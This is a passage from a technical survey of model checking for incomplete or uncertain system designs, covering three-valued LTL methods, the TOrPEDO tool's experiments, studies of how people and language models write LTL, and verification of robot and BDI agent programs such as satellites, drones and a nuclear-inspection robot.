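2. Split the formulas in the node into what must hold now and what must hold at the next step. If there are alternatives, create a node for each. Settle an unknown value only if an alternative needs it.
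3. For each possible next state, create a node with the formulas that must hold there, and return to step 2. Reuse any identical node that already exists.
4. Delete nodes that have no successor, and nodes with an "eventually" or "until" that no path from them fulfils.
5. Answer yes if a starting node remains. A remaining path that fulfils all its obligations also shows how to settle the unknowns.

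The example is a driverless subway train with two states. In s0, the doors are open, and the designer has not decided whether the train is running. In s1, both facts are unknown. The train must eventually run, but never with its doors open. Because the doors are open in s0, the method makes *running* false there. In s1, one alternative makes *running* true and *doors open* false. The path that starts in s0 and then stays in s1 forever satisfies the requirement.

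Each node records the values chosen so far, so a run cannot give the same unknown different values on different visits to a state. This avoids the problem with label-filling described earlier. But each unknown can be open, true or false, so recording k unknowns can multiply the number of nodes by up to 3ᵏ.

The method checks whether some completion satisfies the requirement on every run by listing the completions that contain a violating run and looking for one not on the list. For φ1, four of the sixteen completions are on the list, so such a completion exists. Each extra unknown can double the length of the list. Cerrito and colleagues expect their methods to be much more efficient in practice than generic brute-force algorithms, but had not implemented them when they published the paper.

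They show that all four questions are PSPACE-complete. For unknown values, this agrees with the bound derived earlier for label-filling.

The same procedure handles undetermined transitions if step 3 follows every allowed transition. Missing states are different because a designer who may add any states can attach any desired run to the initial state. The first question then depends only on whether the requirement is consistent with the values in that state. φ2 also no longer holds in every completion of the robot's design, because someone could add a state in which the robot moves while off. Asking for the fewest extra states would be more informative, but Cerrito and colleagues leave efficient algorithms for that to future work.

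A designer who wants to add a charging state should therefore restrict how it connects to the other states, or draw it with unknown values and optional transitions.

### A state that stands for a whole routine

The designer may know when cleaning starts and ends but not what happens in between. *Modeling, refining and analyzing Incomplete Büchi Automata* (Menghi, Spoletini and Ghezzi, 2016) represents such a gap with a black-box state, which the designer later replaces with a whole automaton. The replacement may contain further black boxes, so the designer can work from the top down.

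While a run is in a black box, anything can happen. A requirement is true if it holds on every run, including those that pass through black boxes. It is false if some run that avoids all the black boxes violates it. Otherwise it is unknown.

Suppose CLEANING is a black box and the designer has settled every value in the other states, with *suck* and *reached* both false in MOVING. The four verdicts are then:

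| | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| φ1 | ? | the routine might draw dust away from the site |
| φ2 | ? | the routine might move the robot while it is off |
| φ3 | false | the robot can idle for ever without entering the box |
| φ4 | true | the robot has already moved with the suction off |

True and false verdicts still hold after any valid replacement of the box. The new automaton must provide at least one transition for each way into and out of the box, so a cleaning routine must be reachable from MOVING and have a way back to IDLE. The designer also decides whether the box is an accepting state. If it is not, the model excludes runs that stay inside it forever, so the designer is assuming that cleaning always ends.

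Black boxes can also help locate errors. If a design violates a requirement, the designer can replace one part with a black box and check again. If the verdict is still false, some violation does not involve that part.

When the verdict is unknown, the people building the cleaning routine still need to know what it must achieve. *Dealing with incompleteness in automata-based model checking* (Spoletini, 2016) describes a procedure that computes constraints on the missing parts of a design. If a replacement meets its constraint, the full design satisfies the original requirement. For φ1, the constraint would be that the CLEANING routine draws dust only at the site. The builders can check this without analysing the rest of the robot again.

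### Testing a component without a model

Sometimes the missing part already exists, but the designer cannot see inside it. For example, a supplier may deliver the robot's arrival detector as a working device without source code or a model. In *Model-checking Driven Black-box Testing Algorithms for Systems with Unspecified Components*, Xie and Dang combine a search of the known system with tests of the unknown component.

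Suppose the robot queries the detector at each step to check whether it has arrived, and the designer wants to know whether the robot could travel forever. The algorithm first searches the known part of the robot. If the robot can travel forever without querying the detector, the answer is yes. If no detector responses would let it travel forever, the answer is no. Otherwise, the algorithm collects every path and loop that could keep the robot travelling, along with the detector responses each one requires. It then tests whether the detector gives those responses, resetting it before each new attempt.

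Finite tests can establish infinite behaviour if the tester knows an upper bound m on the number of states in the component. If the robot returns to the same state m + 1 times, the detector must have been in the same internal state on two of those occasions, so the behaviour between them can repeat for ever. Xie and Dang do not give an exact complexity analysis, but they estimate that for LTL requirements the longest test grows in proportion to n·m², where n is the number of states in the known system.

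The result depends on the assumed bound on the number of states. A detector that fails on every trip after the thousandth must count trips, so it has more than a thousand states. A tester who assumed at most ten could miss the fault.

Engineers can also learn a model of the component from its responses and check that model. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues evaluate such combinations of learning, testing and model checking in *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*. They observe that in most applications, engineers use the model checker only at the end.

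### Equal expressiveness but different precision

Partial Kripke structures and modal transition systems belong to the same family. Wei and colleagues report that Godefroid and Jagadeesan, and also Gurfinkel and Chechik, showed that the formalisms in this family can describe the same systems and give equally precise verdicts under the three-valued semantics. A designer can therefore use whichever is more convenient, unknown values or optional transitions.

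Wei and colleagues compare this family with two others. One uses hyper-transitions, which lead to a set of states and require a step to at least one of them. For example, a hyper-transition from CLEANING to {IDLE, OFF} means that the robot must be able to move from CLEANING to IDLE or OFF.

The other family, mixed transition systems, can express this with an extra state, STILL, which stands for "IDLE or OFF". CLEANING has a required transition to STILL and optional transitions to IDLE and OFF. The required transition is not itself an allowed one, but a step to IDLE or OFF satisfies it because both count as STILL.

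All three families are equally expressive, meaning that for every model in one family, each of the others has a model that describes exactly the same finished systems. However, a mixed transition system never needs to be larger than its counterparts and can be exponentially smaller.

Translating a model can still make its verdicts less precise. Suppose the designer asks whether the robot can return to MOVING after it leaves CLEANING. With the hyper-transition, the answer is yes, because both IDLE and OFF have required paths to MOVING. In the translated mixed system, the state STILL has only optional outgoing transitions, so the answer under the standard rules is unknown.

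Wei and colleagues restore the lost precision with a new rule, the reduced semantics. If a formula is true in each of a set of more specific states that together cover a general state, the rule makes it true in the general state too. STILL covers only IDLE and OFF, so the answer becomes yes. With this rule, mixed systems are as precise as those with hyper-transitions.

They tested the rule on two program templates of up to 250 variables, with four properties and two sets of starting states for each. The standard rules left three of the eight cases unknown, while the reduced semantics settled all eight. At the largest size, the reduced semantics slowed one reachability check from 29 to 55 seconds and sped up another check from 1,109 to 547 seconds. These results concern abstractions of programs and the μ-calculus, so they do not show how often agent designers would gain precision on LTL requirements.

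The more flexible formalisms can also describe designs that are impossible to implement. A partial Kripke structure always has a completion, because the designer can fill in the unknown values in any way. A mixed system, however, could require the robot to go from CLEANING to STILL but allow it only to remain in CLEANING. Wei and colleagues report that deciding whether a partial transition system has any implementation is EXPTIME-complete in general.

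### Agents that cannot observe everything

A robot with a poor sensor poses a different problem, because its design may be complete. Suppose the sensor gives the same reading at the cleaning site as on the last stretch before it. The designer asks whether the robot has a strategy that guarantees it will eventually draw dust and will do so only at the site.

With a perfect sensor, the robot could switch on the suction when it arrives. With the poor one, a strategy based only on the current reading must do the same thing in both places. If the suction is on, the robot draws dust too early, and if it is off, the robot never cleans. A strategy that also remembers how long the trip has taken might work.

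Researchers often state such questions in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which can express that a group of agents has a strategy to achieve a goal. According to *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023), checking these formulas under imperfect information is up to PSPACE-complete for memoryless strategies, depending on the version of the logic. For agents that remember everything they have observed, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

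Many methods therefore use two approximations of the agent's task. An upper approximation makes the task easier, and a lower approximation makes it harder. If the agent fails at the easier task, it also fails at the real one, and if it succeeds at the harder task, it also succeeds at the real one. Otherwise, the answer remains unknown. Giving the robot a perfect sensor is one upper approximation, but it is uninformative here because the robot succeeds with that sensor and fails with its own.

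The two-run check of a partial design similarly uses a pessimistic and an optimistic structure. But an unknown verdict from this check may point to a decision the designer has yet to make. In the sensor problem, an unknown verdict means that the approximations are too coarse and the designer needs a more precise analysis or a better sensor.

Three-valued and approximate methods for agents with imperfect information date back to at least 2018. *Towards the Verification of Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information* (2021) cites several, including Belardinelli and Malvone's three-valued approach, published in 2020.

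*Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (Belardinelli, Ferrando and colleagues, 2023) applies the technique to a more expressive logic, whose formulas can refer to individual strategies. The agents observe the whole state, and the uncertainty comes from merging similar states to make the model smaller. The method keeps a smaller set of actions that certainly work in the merged states, and a larger set that may work. The claim that an agent has a winning strategy is true if a strategy using only the smaller set wins, and false if every strategy using the larger set loses. True and false verdicts on the reduced model also hold for the original.

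The method was tested on a scheduler that gives processes access to a shared resource. With three processes, the original model took about an hour to check, and with four or more, the check exceeded the three-hour limit. With nine processes, merging reduced the model from 2,817 states to 12. Building the smaller model took about 18 minutes, and checking it took less than 30 seconds. The tool still had to build the full model first, and with ten processes that model no longer fit in memory.

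The tool gave a true or false answer on 83% of 10,000 randomly generated formulas for the same scheduler. That figure may not hold for other systems, because the researchers assumed that an expert on the scheduler had chosen which states to merge, and random formulas may differ from the requirements engineers write.

Kurpiewski (2025), in *E-voting, Card Games, and Drone Teams*, returns to imperfect information and computes lower and upper bounds for agents without memory. The lower bound uses an operator that makes agents commit to one strategy across situations they cannot tell apart. Kurpiewski built these methods into a tool called STV and applied it to drone teams, factory robots, the card game bridge and electronic voting. In many cases, the tool handled models with millions of states that exact methods could not check. The lower bound is not always tight, so it may miss a working strategy.

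## Experiments on the tools and on the people who use them

Menghi and colleagues used three small telephone examples from the literature (a caller, a callee, and the two combined) to measure how large topological proofs are and how often a re-check is enough.

The three examples each have an initial version and three revisions, making twelve designs of five to seven states. Other researchers had already used the examples to evaluate χChek, a model checker for logics with more than two truth values. The final version of each example is complete, but in some earlier versions almost all the truth values are unknown. In the third version of the combined example, 38 of the 42 are unknown. Menghi and colleagues chose five requirements for each example and checked them on all four versions, making 60 analyses.

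### How much of a design the proofs fix

The requirement was false in 14 of the 60 analyses, and TOrPEDO returned a proof in the other 46. Menghi and colleagues measured the size of a proof by counting the truth values, transitions and initial states that it fixes. The average proof fixes 42% of its design, which they report as "about 60% smaller" than the design, but few proofs are close to that average.

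| Share of the design that the proof fixes | Number of proofs |
|---|---|
| under 5% | 7 |
| 16% to 29% | 12 |
| 45% to 74% | 27 |

The largest group consists mostly of requirements that must hold at every step. For example, the first caller design has 30 truth values, 21 transitions and one initial state. The proof that a connected phone is always active has size 28, the number needed to fix all 21 transitions, the initial state and one truth value in each of the six states. The robot's proofs of φ1 and φ2 follow the same pattern and fix 14 of its 26 elements, or 54%. Such a proof lets the designer change most truth values but none of the transitions.

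The seven smallest proofs each fix only two elements. One proves the requirement that the phone is connected either forever or until it is on the hook. The phone starts on the hook, so the requirement holds immediately, and the proof needs only the initial state and that one truth value.

### How often a re-check is enough

The designs went through three rounds of revision, and TOrPEDO re-checked each requirement that had a proof from the previous version. In the published table, 31 of the 39 re-checks passed, or 79%, though Menghi and colleagues gave the figure as about 78% in their 2020 paper. In the first two rounds, 24 of 25 passed, compared with only 7 of 14 in the last round, which removed all remaining unknowns.

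In all eight failures, the revised design did violate the requirement. This accuracy is surprising because the re-check compares only parts of two designs. With the robot, for example, it also rejected harmless changes.

Some of the reported passes also conflict with the published proof sizes. One proof for the combined example fixes 53 elements, but the next version has a total size of only 42, so it cannot contain everything the proof requires. Another pass involves the callee, whose third version had only a possible proof for one requirement. Such a proof must rely on at least one unknown value, or the verdict would have been true. The final version has no unknown values, so an exact comparison should have failed.

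Several other passes are doubtful because the number of transitions changed, even though the earlier proof appears to hold all of them fixed. The reported results exactly match what a new analysis would show about whether each requirement was still true or unknown. Either table may contain an error, but 79% is probably too high for the re-check as Menghi and colleagues define it.

Even a 79% pass rate would save little computing time for a designer who only wants verdicts. At that rate, a proof would pass the re-check for about four revisions on average before failing, so re-checking would save time only if one run of the model checker took more than about a quarter as long as extracting the proof. Menghi and colleagues report that the model checker's running time is negligible compared with proof extraction. The re-check does save time for a designer who would otherwise extract a new proof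 after every revision, but each analysis of the telephone examples took less than a minute.

The stronger argument for topological proofs is that designers can use them to see what can safely change before changing it. The telephone experiment does not test this benefit, because it used existing revisions that were made without the proofs.

### Running time and model size

The telephone designs were too small for a useful speed test, so Menghi and colleagues built larger ones from a model of the signals at a railway crossing. They joined copies of the model with random transitions to make designs of 10, 20, 30 and 40 states. They then checked two requirements: that the red light comes on infinitely often, which was true, and that the green light does, which was unknown.

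The experiments compared the 2020 version of TOrPEDO with the 2021 version, which uses the solver Z3. Each run was limited to two hours on a desktop computer with 32 GB of memory. The 2021 version used the bound of 86 mentioned earlier.

| | 2020 version | 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| Runs finished within two hours | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Largest design, red-light requirement | 20 states | 40 states |
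| Largest design, green-light requirement | 10 states | 40 states |
| Average time on the three runs that both finished | 15 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

The new version is clearly faster, but the averages depend heavily on the 20-state run, where it saved about 36 minutes, compared with two or three minutes on each of the 10-state runs. The experiment also used only one random design of each size, so it does not show how much the time varies between designs of the same size.

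The limit of about 40 states applies to extracting proofs, not to finding verdicts. A designer who needs only a verdict and a counterexample can run an ordinary model checker twice. Other three-valued and approximate methods have handled much larger problems, such as the program templates of Wei and colleagues and Kurpiewski's models of agents with limited information. These tools solve different problems from TOrPEDO, so their speeds can't be compared directly, but the results suggest that uncertainty in a model does not by itself limit a checker to a few dozen states.

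Forty states may be enough for an agent's decision logic if the designer models only the main modes of operation, as in the vacuum-cleaner robot. But a few extra details can exceed that limit. Four independent yes-or-no facts, such as whether the battery is low or the dust container is full, could multiply the robot's four states by 16, giving 64.

### A gene network taken through four revisions

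The gene model mentioned earlier, which Menghi and colleagues also analysed with TOrPEDO, has 64 states, one for each combination of active and inactive genes among the six. All 64 are initial states because the network can start in any of them. Four truth values were unknown.

The researchers wrote three requirements and discussed them with experts in the field. One was that when the gene Fus3 is active, the gene Dig1/2 is inactive at the next step. The first analysis found one requirement true, one unknown and one false. They then revised the design four times.

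| Revision | Change | What the researchers ran |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | set the gene Msg5 to inactive in states that the proofs did not mention | re-check |
| 2 | added transitions that the proofs did not rule out | re-check |
| 3 | settled the unknown value of Ste11 to satisfy the second requirement | new analysis |
| 4 | changed several values to satisfy the third requirement | new analysis |

The first two revisions show how a designer can use a proof to plan changes. The researchers looked for parts of the design that the proofs did not constrain, changed them, and used the re-check to confirm that the earlier results still applied. After the last two revisions, they had to run the analysis again.

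The final revision is hard to interpret because Menghi and colleagues say the real pathway should not satisfy the third requirement, yet they change the design until the design satisfies it. The revision shows that a counterexample can guide a change, but not that the change made the biological model more accurate.

The researchers conclude that TOrPEDO effectively supported the design work, but they built the tool, chose the requirements and made all the revisions themselves. They also had no comparison group using an ordinary model checker. The example therefore shows that the procedure can be carried out on a 64-state design, but not that other designers would work faster or make fewer mistakes with it. The researchers do not report how long the analyses took, so the example also provides little evidence about speed beyond 40 states.

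### How accurately people read and write LTL

A model checker gives a correct answer for the formula it receives, even if that formula does not express what the designer meant. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied how often people make this mistake. In four rounds of surveys between 2020 and 2022, they asked students and researchers to translate short LTL formulas into English and English sentences into LTL. Most questions were about simple systems, such as a panel with red, green and blue lights.

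Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later surveyed other groups in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. These included attendees of a research symposium, who answered questions about both standard LTL and a version for finite runs, and students in an embedded-systems course, who were new to temporal logic. The table shows the share of wrong answers. The first three rows are from the earlier study and the last three are from the later one.

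| Group | Reading formulas | Writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students in a logic course, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students in a logic course, 2022 | 24% | 47% |
| 24 symposium respondents, 2023 | 20% | 34% |
| 31 embedded-systems students, before a lecture on LTL | 48% | 66% |
| 24 embedded-systems students, after the lecture | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different questions, so small differences between rows mean little. But every group, including people who work with temporal logic professionally, made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them.

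The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out an "always". Suppose the designer of the robot writes φ1 as *suck* → *reached* instead of G(*suck* → *reached*). The formula then applies only to the first state, OFF, where the suction is off, so it evaluates to true instead of unknown. The designer gets no warning that the robot might draw dust on the way to the site.

A topological proof could help the designer notice this mistake. The proof for the shorter formula would fix only the initial state and the value of *suck* in OFF, so the designer could see that the rest of the design has no effect on the requirement. The seven tiny proofs in the telephone experiment have the same form. A very small proof may therefore mean that a requirement is weaker than the designer intended. Menghi and colleagues did not test whether designers notice when a proof is this small.

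Another common mistake was confusing "until" with "weak until". Half the students in the 2021 round of the first study did so when reading formulas, as did nine of the eleven in 2022. Two of the robot's four requirements use "weak until", so a designer who confuses the operators could misread those requirements.

The error rates partly reflect how the surveys were run and graded. Students could check the syntax of their formulas but were asked not to use tools that check the meaning. Some answers were marked wrong even though they fitted a reasonable reading of the English. "Blue will turn on", for example, can mean that the blue light is on now or later, or that it must change from off to on. The researchers classified 18 of the students' 2021 answers as reasonable variants of this kind.

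Training can make a large difference. According to the later study, students in a specialised course on self-programming agents at a British university answered 92% of the standard LTL questions correctly in 2023. They had attended a lecture on LTL and completed the questions as homework. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated tutor, built to help learners elsewhere, that looks for known misconceptions and adapts its questions to the learner.

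### Whether example runs help

When a requirement fails, the designer has to work out why from the counterexample. Wickström (2025), in *Computer Says No*, writes that users of LTL testing tools often get only "false" and perhaps a run, and must study the run and the specification until they find the problem. He argues that tools should explain the failure in their error messages. TOrPEDO's counterexamples have the same limitation because they are bare lists of states.

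Most people can judge whether a given run satisfies a formula. In the later survey, symposium respondents got 8% of these questions wrong, compared with 34% when they had to write formulas. The embedded-systems students got 27% wrong before their lecture and 20% after it. Finding the cause of a violation in a design is harder, because the designer also has to decide what to change.

The closest experimental evidence on the value of runs comes from Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. Their tool, PICK, helps people choose between several candidate formulas for the same English requirement. It works as follows:

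1. A language model or another source supplies the candidates.
2. The tool finds runs that some candidates allow and others forbid.
3. The user accepts or rejects each run, without having to read the formulas.
4. The tool eliminates candidates that repeatedly disagree with the user and continues until one or none remains.

The tool could show a run in which the robot first stays off and later draws dust while away from the site. A designer who rejected that run would be voting against the version of φ1 without "always".

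The researchers tested PICK on three LTL problems with participants recruited online, who did not need to know LTL. The candidates were formulas that people had written in the two earlier studies, including the correct one. Participants ended with the correct formula in 84 of 150 attempts, or 56%. LTL-trained people in those studies had written a correct formula for the same problems 43% and 44% of the time.

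This comparison favours the novices, because they only had to recognise the right formula among three to nine candidates, while the trained people had to write one. The advantage was statistically significant for only one of the problems, which required the red light to be on in exactly one state. Participants who found the right formula typically judged 8 to 16 runs per problem, so the method takes some effort.

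Prasad and colleagues ran a fairer comparison using regular expressions, which describe patterns in text. One group of 50 people chose from a list of candidates without help, while two other groups of 50 judged example strings. On one problem, 22% of the first group chose correctly, compared with 60% and 72% of the other two. On another problem, the scores of 50% and 58% did not differ significantly. Concrete examples seem to help people choose the right formal expression, at least for some problems. These experiments did not test whether an explained counterexample helps people repair a faulty design.

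The studies of LTL also use only complete runs, in which every fact is either true or false. They do not show whether designers understand what an unknown verdict means, or whether they might mistake a possible proof for a guarantee.

### Language models as translators

A designer could also ask a language model to write the formulas. *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models do this, using 306 requirements based on the *Little Tricky Logic* survey and 141 based on textbooks. Each model received the English sentence and the atomic propositions to use. The model checker NuSMV then tested whether the model's formula was logically equivalent to the correct one, so a formula written differently could still count as correct.

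Averaged over all models and types of prompt, only 24% of the formulas were equivalent to the correct ones, and about half were not valid LTL. The type of prompt made a large difference. In one type, the model completed Python code that built the formula from predefined parts, which prevented many syntax errors. A Claude model with this prompt achieved the best result, 72%.

That best result is about the same as the 72% of formulas that researchers wrote correctly in the 2021 survey, although the sets of questions were not identical. Some of the questions may also have been in the models' training data, because the survey data were public. The models' most common mistakes resembled those that people make. They often applied a temporal operator to the wrong part of a sentence, or confused "always" with "eventually".

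Danso and colleagues then tested a newer model, Claude 4.5, on 56 security requirements, such as rules about when users must log in again. When they supplied the propositions, between 37.5% and 59.4% of the model's formulas were equivalent to the correct ones, depending on the prompt. These percentages exclude formulas that NuSMV could not compare with the correct answer. They are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests that only 32 of the 56 formulas were counted. If so, the best prompt produced 19 correct translations out of 56, or 34%.

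When the model had to choose its own propositions, it got between 40% and 47% right. The researchers matched those propositions to the correct ones by hand before comparing the formulas. A designer with a finished state machine avoids much of this difficulty because the design already defines propositions such as *suck* and *reached*.

The models in these tests all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do. A more capable model may make far fewer logical mistakes, but it still cannot infer the designer's intended meaning from an ambiguous sentence alone. For example, the requirement that the robot "must move before it may draw dust" could apply only once, as in φ4, or before every cleaning. An example run with two cleanings could show the designer the difference.

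## Case studies on robots and rule-based software agents

Most experiments on partial models have used telephones, railway signals or genes, but Menghi, Garcia and colleagues have applied the two-run method to robots. Their paper *Multi-Robot LTL Planning Under Uncertainty* (2018) presents MAPmAKER, a planner for teams of robots that have an incomplete map.

### Planning with an incomplete map

A planner takes a model of the robots and their surroundings, together with a mission, and computes a sequence of states and actions that fulfils the mission. This plan is a run of the model. A model checker must show that every run satisfies a requirement, but a planner needs only one run that fulfils the mission, because the robots choose their own actions.

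The example is set in a damaged building with four rooms, divided into 30 cells. One robot loads debris onto a second, which carries it away. A third photographs a container that may have leaked toxic chemicals. Each robot has its own LTL mission. The third robot's mission is G F(take_snapshot ∧ F send_info), which means that it must repeatedly take a picture and, at once or later, send one.

The model can leave three kinds of fact unknown:

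- whether a robot can get from one cell to another, since rubble may block the way
- whether an action works, since the second robot's dump mechanism may fail on large debris
- whether two robots can meet in a cell, since a fallen roof may leave too little space

A definitive plan relies only on settled facts, while a possible plan may also rely on unknown ones. For example, the camera robot has a definitive plan to move three cells to a place where it can certainly send its pictures. It also has a possible plan to try the cell next to its starting point, where the network may not work.

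MAPmAKER finds both kinds of plan with an ordinary planner:

1. It divides the team into dependency classes. Two robots belong to the same class if one robot's mission mentions a service that the other provides, or if they may have to meet. The two debris robots form one class and the camera robot forms another.
2. For each class, it assumes that every unknown fact is unfavourable and calls the planner. Any plan that results is definitive.
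3. It assumes that every unknown fact is favourable and calls the planner again. A plan found only in this step is possible but not definitive.
4. If both calls succeed, a policy set by the user decides which plan the robots follow.
5. If a robot discovers on the way that a passage is blocked or an action does not work, the planner runs again with the corrected model.

A possible plan is worth trying only if the unknown facts could turn out in a way that fulfils the mission. The three-valued semantics does not always guarantee this, as the earlier examples of unnecessary "unknown" verdicts showed. In their evaluation, Menghi and colleagues therefore used self-minimizing missions, for which the guarantee holds.

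The researchers simulated two robots on two maps from earlier work: the 169-cell arena of a robot competition and an apartment of about 80 m² in a residence for older people. One robot had to reach a place where it could provide one service and then provide one of two others. The second had to keep providing either of its own services and meet the first robot to help it. They then made some facts unknown and compared two strategies. In one, the robots followed possible plans and replanned when necessary. In the other, the robots treated everything unknown as impossible.

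The table counts all 54 simulations by how the route of the robots that followed possible plans compared with the route of the cautious robots.

| Unknown fact | Shorter | Same length | Longer | Cautious robots had no plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whether a passage is open | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| whether an action works | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| whether robots can meet | 7 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| total | 17 | 18 | 12 | 7 |

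The last column shows the clearest benefit. In those cases, only the robots that would try an uncertain passage could complete the mission. In all twelve cases with a longer route, at least one unknown fact had turned out to be unfavorable. At worst, the route was 1.9 times as long.

Planning took an average of 1,982 seconds with possible plans and 400 seconds without them, but the published timings are inconsistent. The shortest time with possible plans was reportedly 991 seconds and the longest without them 534 seconds, so planning with possible plans should have taken at least 1.8 times as long in every simulation. Yet some of the published ratios are as low as 1.2.

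When the researchers added a third robot that did not depend on the other two, MAPmAKER found plans within an hour in every configuration if the team was divided, but found none in that time if it was not.

The results provide little evidence of how often optimism helps in practice, because the researchers chose the unknown facts themselves and arranged for some to turn out well and others badly. They left tests on real robots, and the choice of a good policy for step 4, to future work. A failed attempt in these missions also led only to a detour, whereas a robot that drives onto a damaged floor to find out whether it is safe may be unable to replan if it isn't.

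### Agents with explicit beliefs and goals

Other researchers have checked agents whose programs are complete but whose surroundings are uncertain. Many of these agents follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) approach. The program stores beliefs (statements it treats as true), goals (desired situations) and intentions (goals it is pursuing with a chosen plan). Its rules determine what the agent does when it has certain beliefs and goals. For example, if a search robot sees nobody in its square and other squares remain unchecked, a rule might make it mark the square as empty and move on.

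*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) checks such programs with Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). AJPF runs the program itself in a special Java virtual machine that can return to any earlier choice and try the other options, whereas most model checkers need a separate model of the program. The requirements it checks combine LTL with operators for what the agent believes, wants, intends and has just done. They cannot use LTL's "next" operator, partly because it is unclear what counts as one step of such a program.

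AJPF does not need a detailed model of the outside world. The researchers list the perceptions the agent can receive and write a small test environment that supplies them at random. The checker explores every outcome of each random choice, so it covers all combinations of the listed perceptions, including contradictory ones.

The simplest example is a robot that searches a three-by-three grid for a person buried in rubble. Each time the robot checks its sensors, it may or may not see someone. AJPF proved that if the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. AJPF also proved that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it eventually believes it has visited every square.

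Neither result guarantees that the robot will find the person. To prove that it will, Dennis and colleagues also assumed that the sensors are accurate, the robot is always where it believes it is, and the person does not move. They then used a separate theorem prover to derive that the robot eventually finds the person. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the person could keep moving to squares that the robot has already checked.

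### Satellites, cars and uncrewed aircraft

The satellite study is a stronger test because the developers had not written the software with verification in mind. The program controlled a satellite that had to take a position in a formation and switch to a spare if a fuel line broke. The developers had already tested it in simulation, with a "gremlin" program that caused hardware failures, and on physical models in a laboratory.

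Model checking still found gaps. For example, the program had no suitable rule for a report of a broken thruster after it had already abandoned a manoeuvre, or for a repaired thruster that was reported broken again. The developers added rules for these cases. Their tests had missed such rapid changes, but AJPF covered them automatically because it allowed any perception to follow any other.

| What the checker allowed | What it proved | States | Time |
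|---|---|---|---|
| no thruster failures | if planning and flight succeed, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 seconds |
| failures in all three thrusters | if planning succeeds, it eventually believes that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 79 minutes |
| failures in one thruster | if planning, flight and repair succeed and it never gives up because of a failure, it eventually believes it is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 minutes |

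The result in the last row covers only one thruster because the assumptions needed for all three made the formula's automaton too large to build in a reasonable time. One of the assumptions also rules out a decision by the satellite program itself to give up, so the proof does not show that the program gives up only when it should.

For a car with adaptive cruise control, Dennis and colleagues combined their method with other researchers' proof, based on the equations of motion, that cars do not collide if they accelerate only at a safe distance. They used AJPF to show that the program accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe, even if the sensors report that the driver is braking and accelerating at the same time. The combined result still depends on the program receiving the correct value for "safe".

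*Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers* adds probabilities to the checking of an agent that controls an uncrewed aircraft. Dennis, Fisher and Webster used AJPF to explore the agent program and export the resulting model to Prism, a probabilistic model checker. The agent was required to take evasive action whenever a collision was possible, but its radar detected only 90% of potential collisions. Prism calculated a 90% probability that the aircraft would meet the requirement. In a fuller model that also included take-off, air traffic control and navigation instructions, the probability of an evasive manoeuvre fell to 30%. This is not the aircraft's chance of avoiding a collision, because it might instead land or change course on instruction.

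The published model also shows that a formula can fail to express the intended requirement. After the aircraft evades once, the radar may fail to detect a second potential collision. This still counts as evaded under the formula because the last recorded action is the earlier manoeuvre. Requiring a new manoeuvre each time would give a probability lower than 90%.

Exporting the models also showed that AJPF is slow mainly because it takes a long time to explore the program. For a program that coordinated four satellites, exploration took AJPF between 5 and 9 minutes, depending on the requirement. Spin, an established model checker, then checked the exported model in 2 to 22 seconds. AJPF ran out of memory on the most complex requirement when it worked alone, but Spin could check it. An engineer with many requirements can therefore save time by exploring the program once and checking every requirement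 on the exported model.

### A nuclear-inspection robot

Researchers continue to use AJPF. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025), a paper from the workshop on Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems, presents a safety system for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, and a separate BDI agent stops it if an obstacle comes within 5 cm. The agent's only rule is that if it believes an obstacle is too close, it sends a stop command and records the belief that the robot has stopped.

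AJPF verified G(too_close → F stopped), where both propositions refer to the agent's beliefs. This is weaker than the original requirement that the robot stop immediately. AJPF cannot express time limits, so the formula would also be true of a robot that stopped only after hitting the obstacle. The agent also records "stopped" without checking the wheels, so the proof shows only that the rule runs to its end.

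The test environment may have a more serious problem. The published excerpt supplies the perception "stopped" at random but never "too close". If the full code doesn't supply "too close" either, the condition in the formula never arises, and AJPF would report success for any agent.

The researchers also used Dafny, a language with a built-in proof tool, to verify the component that blocks driving commands after a stop signal. The proof covers a simplified version written in Dafny, while the robot runs Python code. The two versions may differ in when the robot can move again. In the Dafny version, a stop lasts until a message cancels it, but Benjumea and colleagues say the robot resumes driving when stop signals cease.

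The practical tests are therefore important evidence. The researchers ran the robot in a simulated nuclear store and in a laboratory, where they moved obstacles into its path. It stopped in every laboratory test, though they do not report how many they ran. They note that a stationary robot may still be unsafe, for instance if it has stopped beside a hazard. The safety agent shares a laser scanner and a computer with the navigation software, so one fault could disable both.

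*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes an architecture that includes a BDI agent, partly because AJPF can check the code that will run in operation. The paper also suggests translating the verified formulas into ordinary language so that people without training in logic can compare them with the requirements.

### A drone with explicit assumptions about its surroundings

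In *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions*, Dinh and Holvoet wrote their assumptions directly in LTL. Their example is a drone that flies to a series of inspection points around electricity pylons. Its decision-making component uses 16 variables, such as whether the battery is "ok", "low" or "critical". Small state machines called monitors calculate these values from distances, battery readings and messages from the operator.

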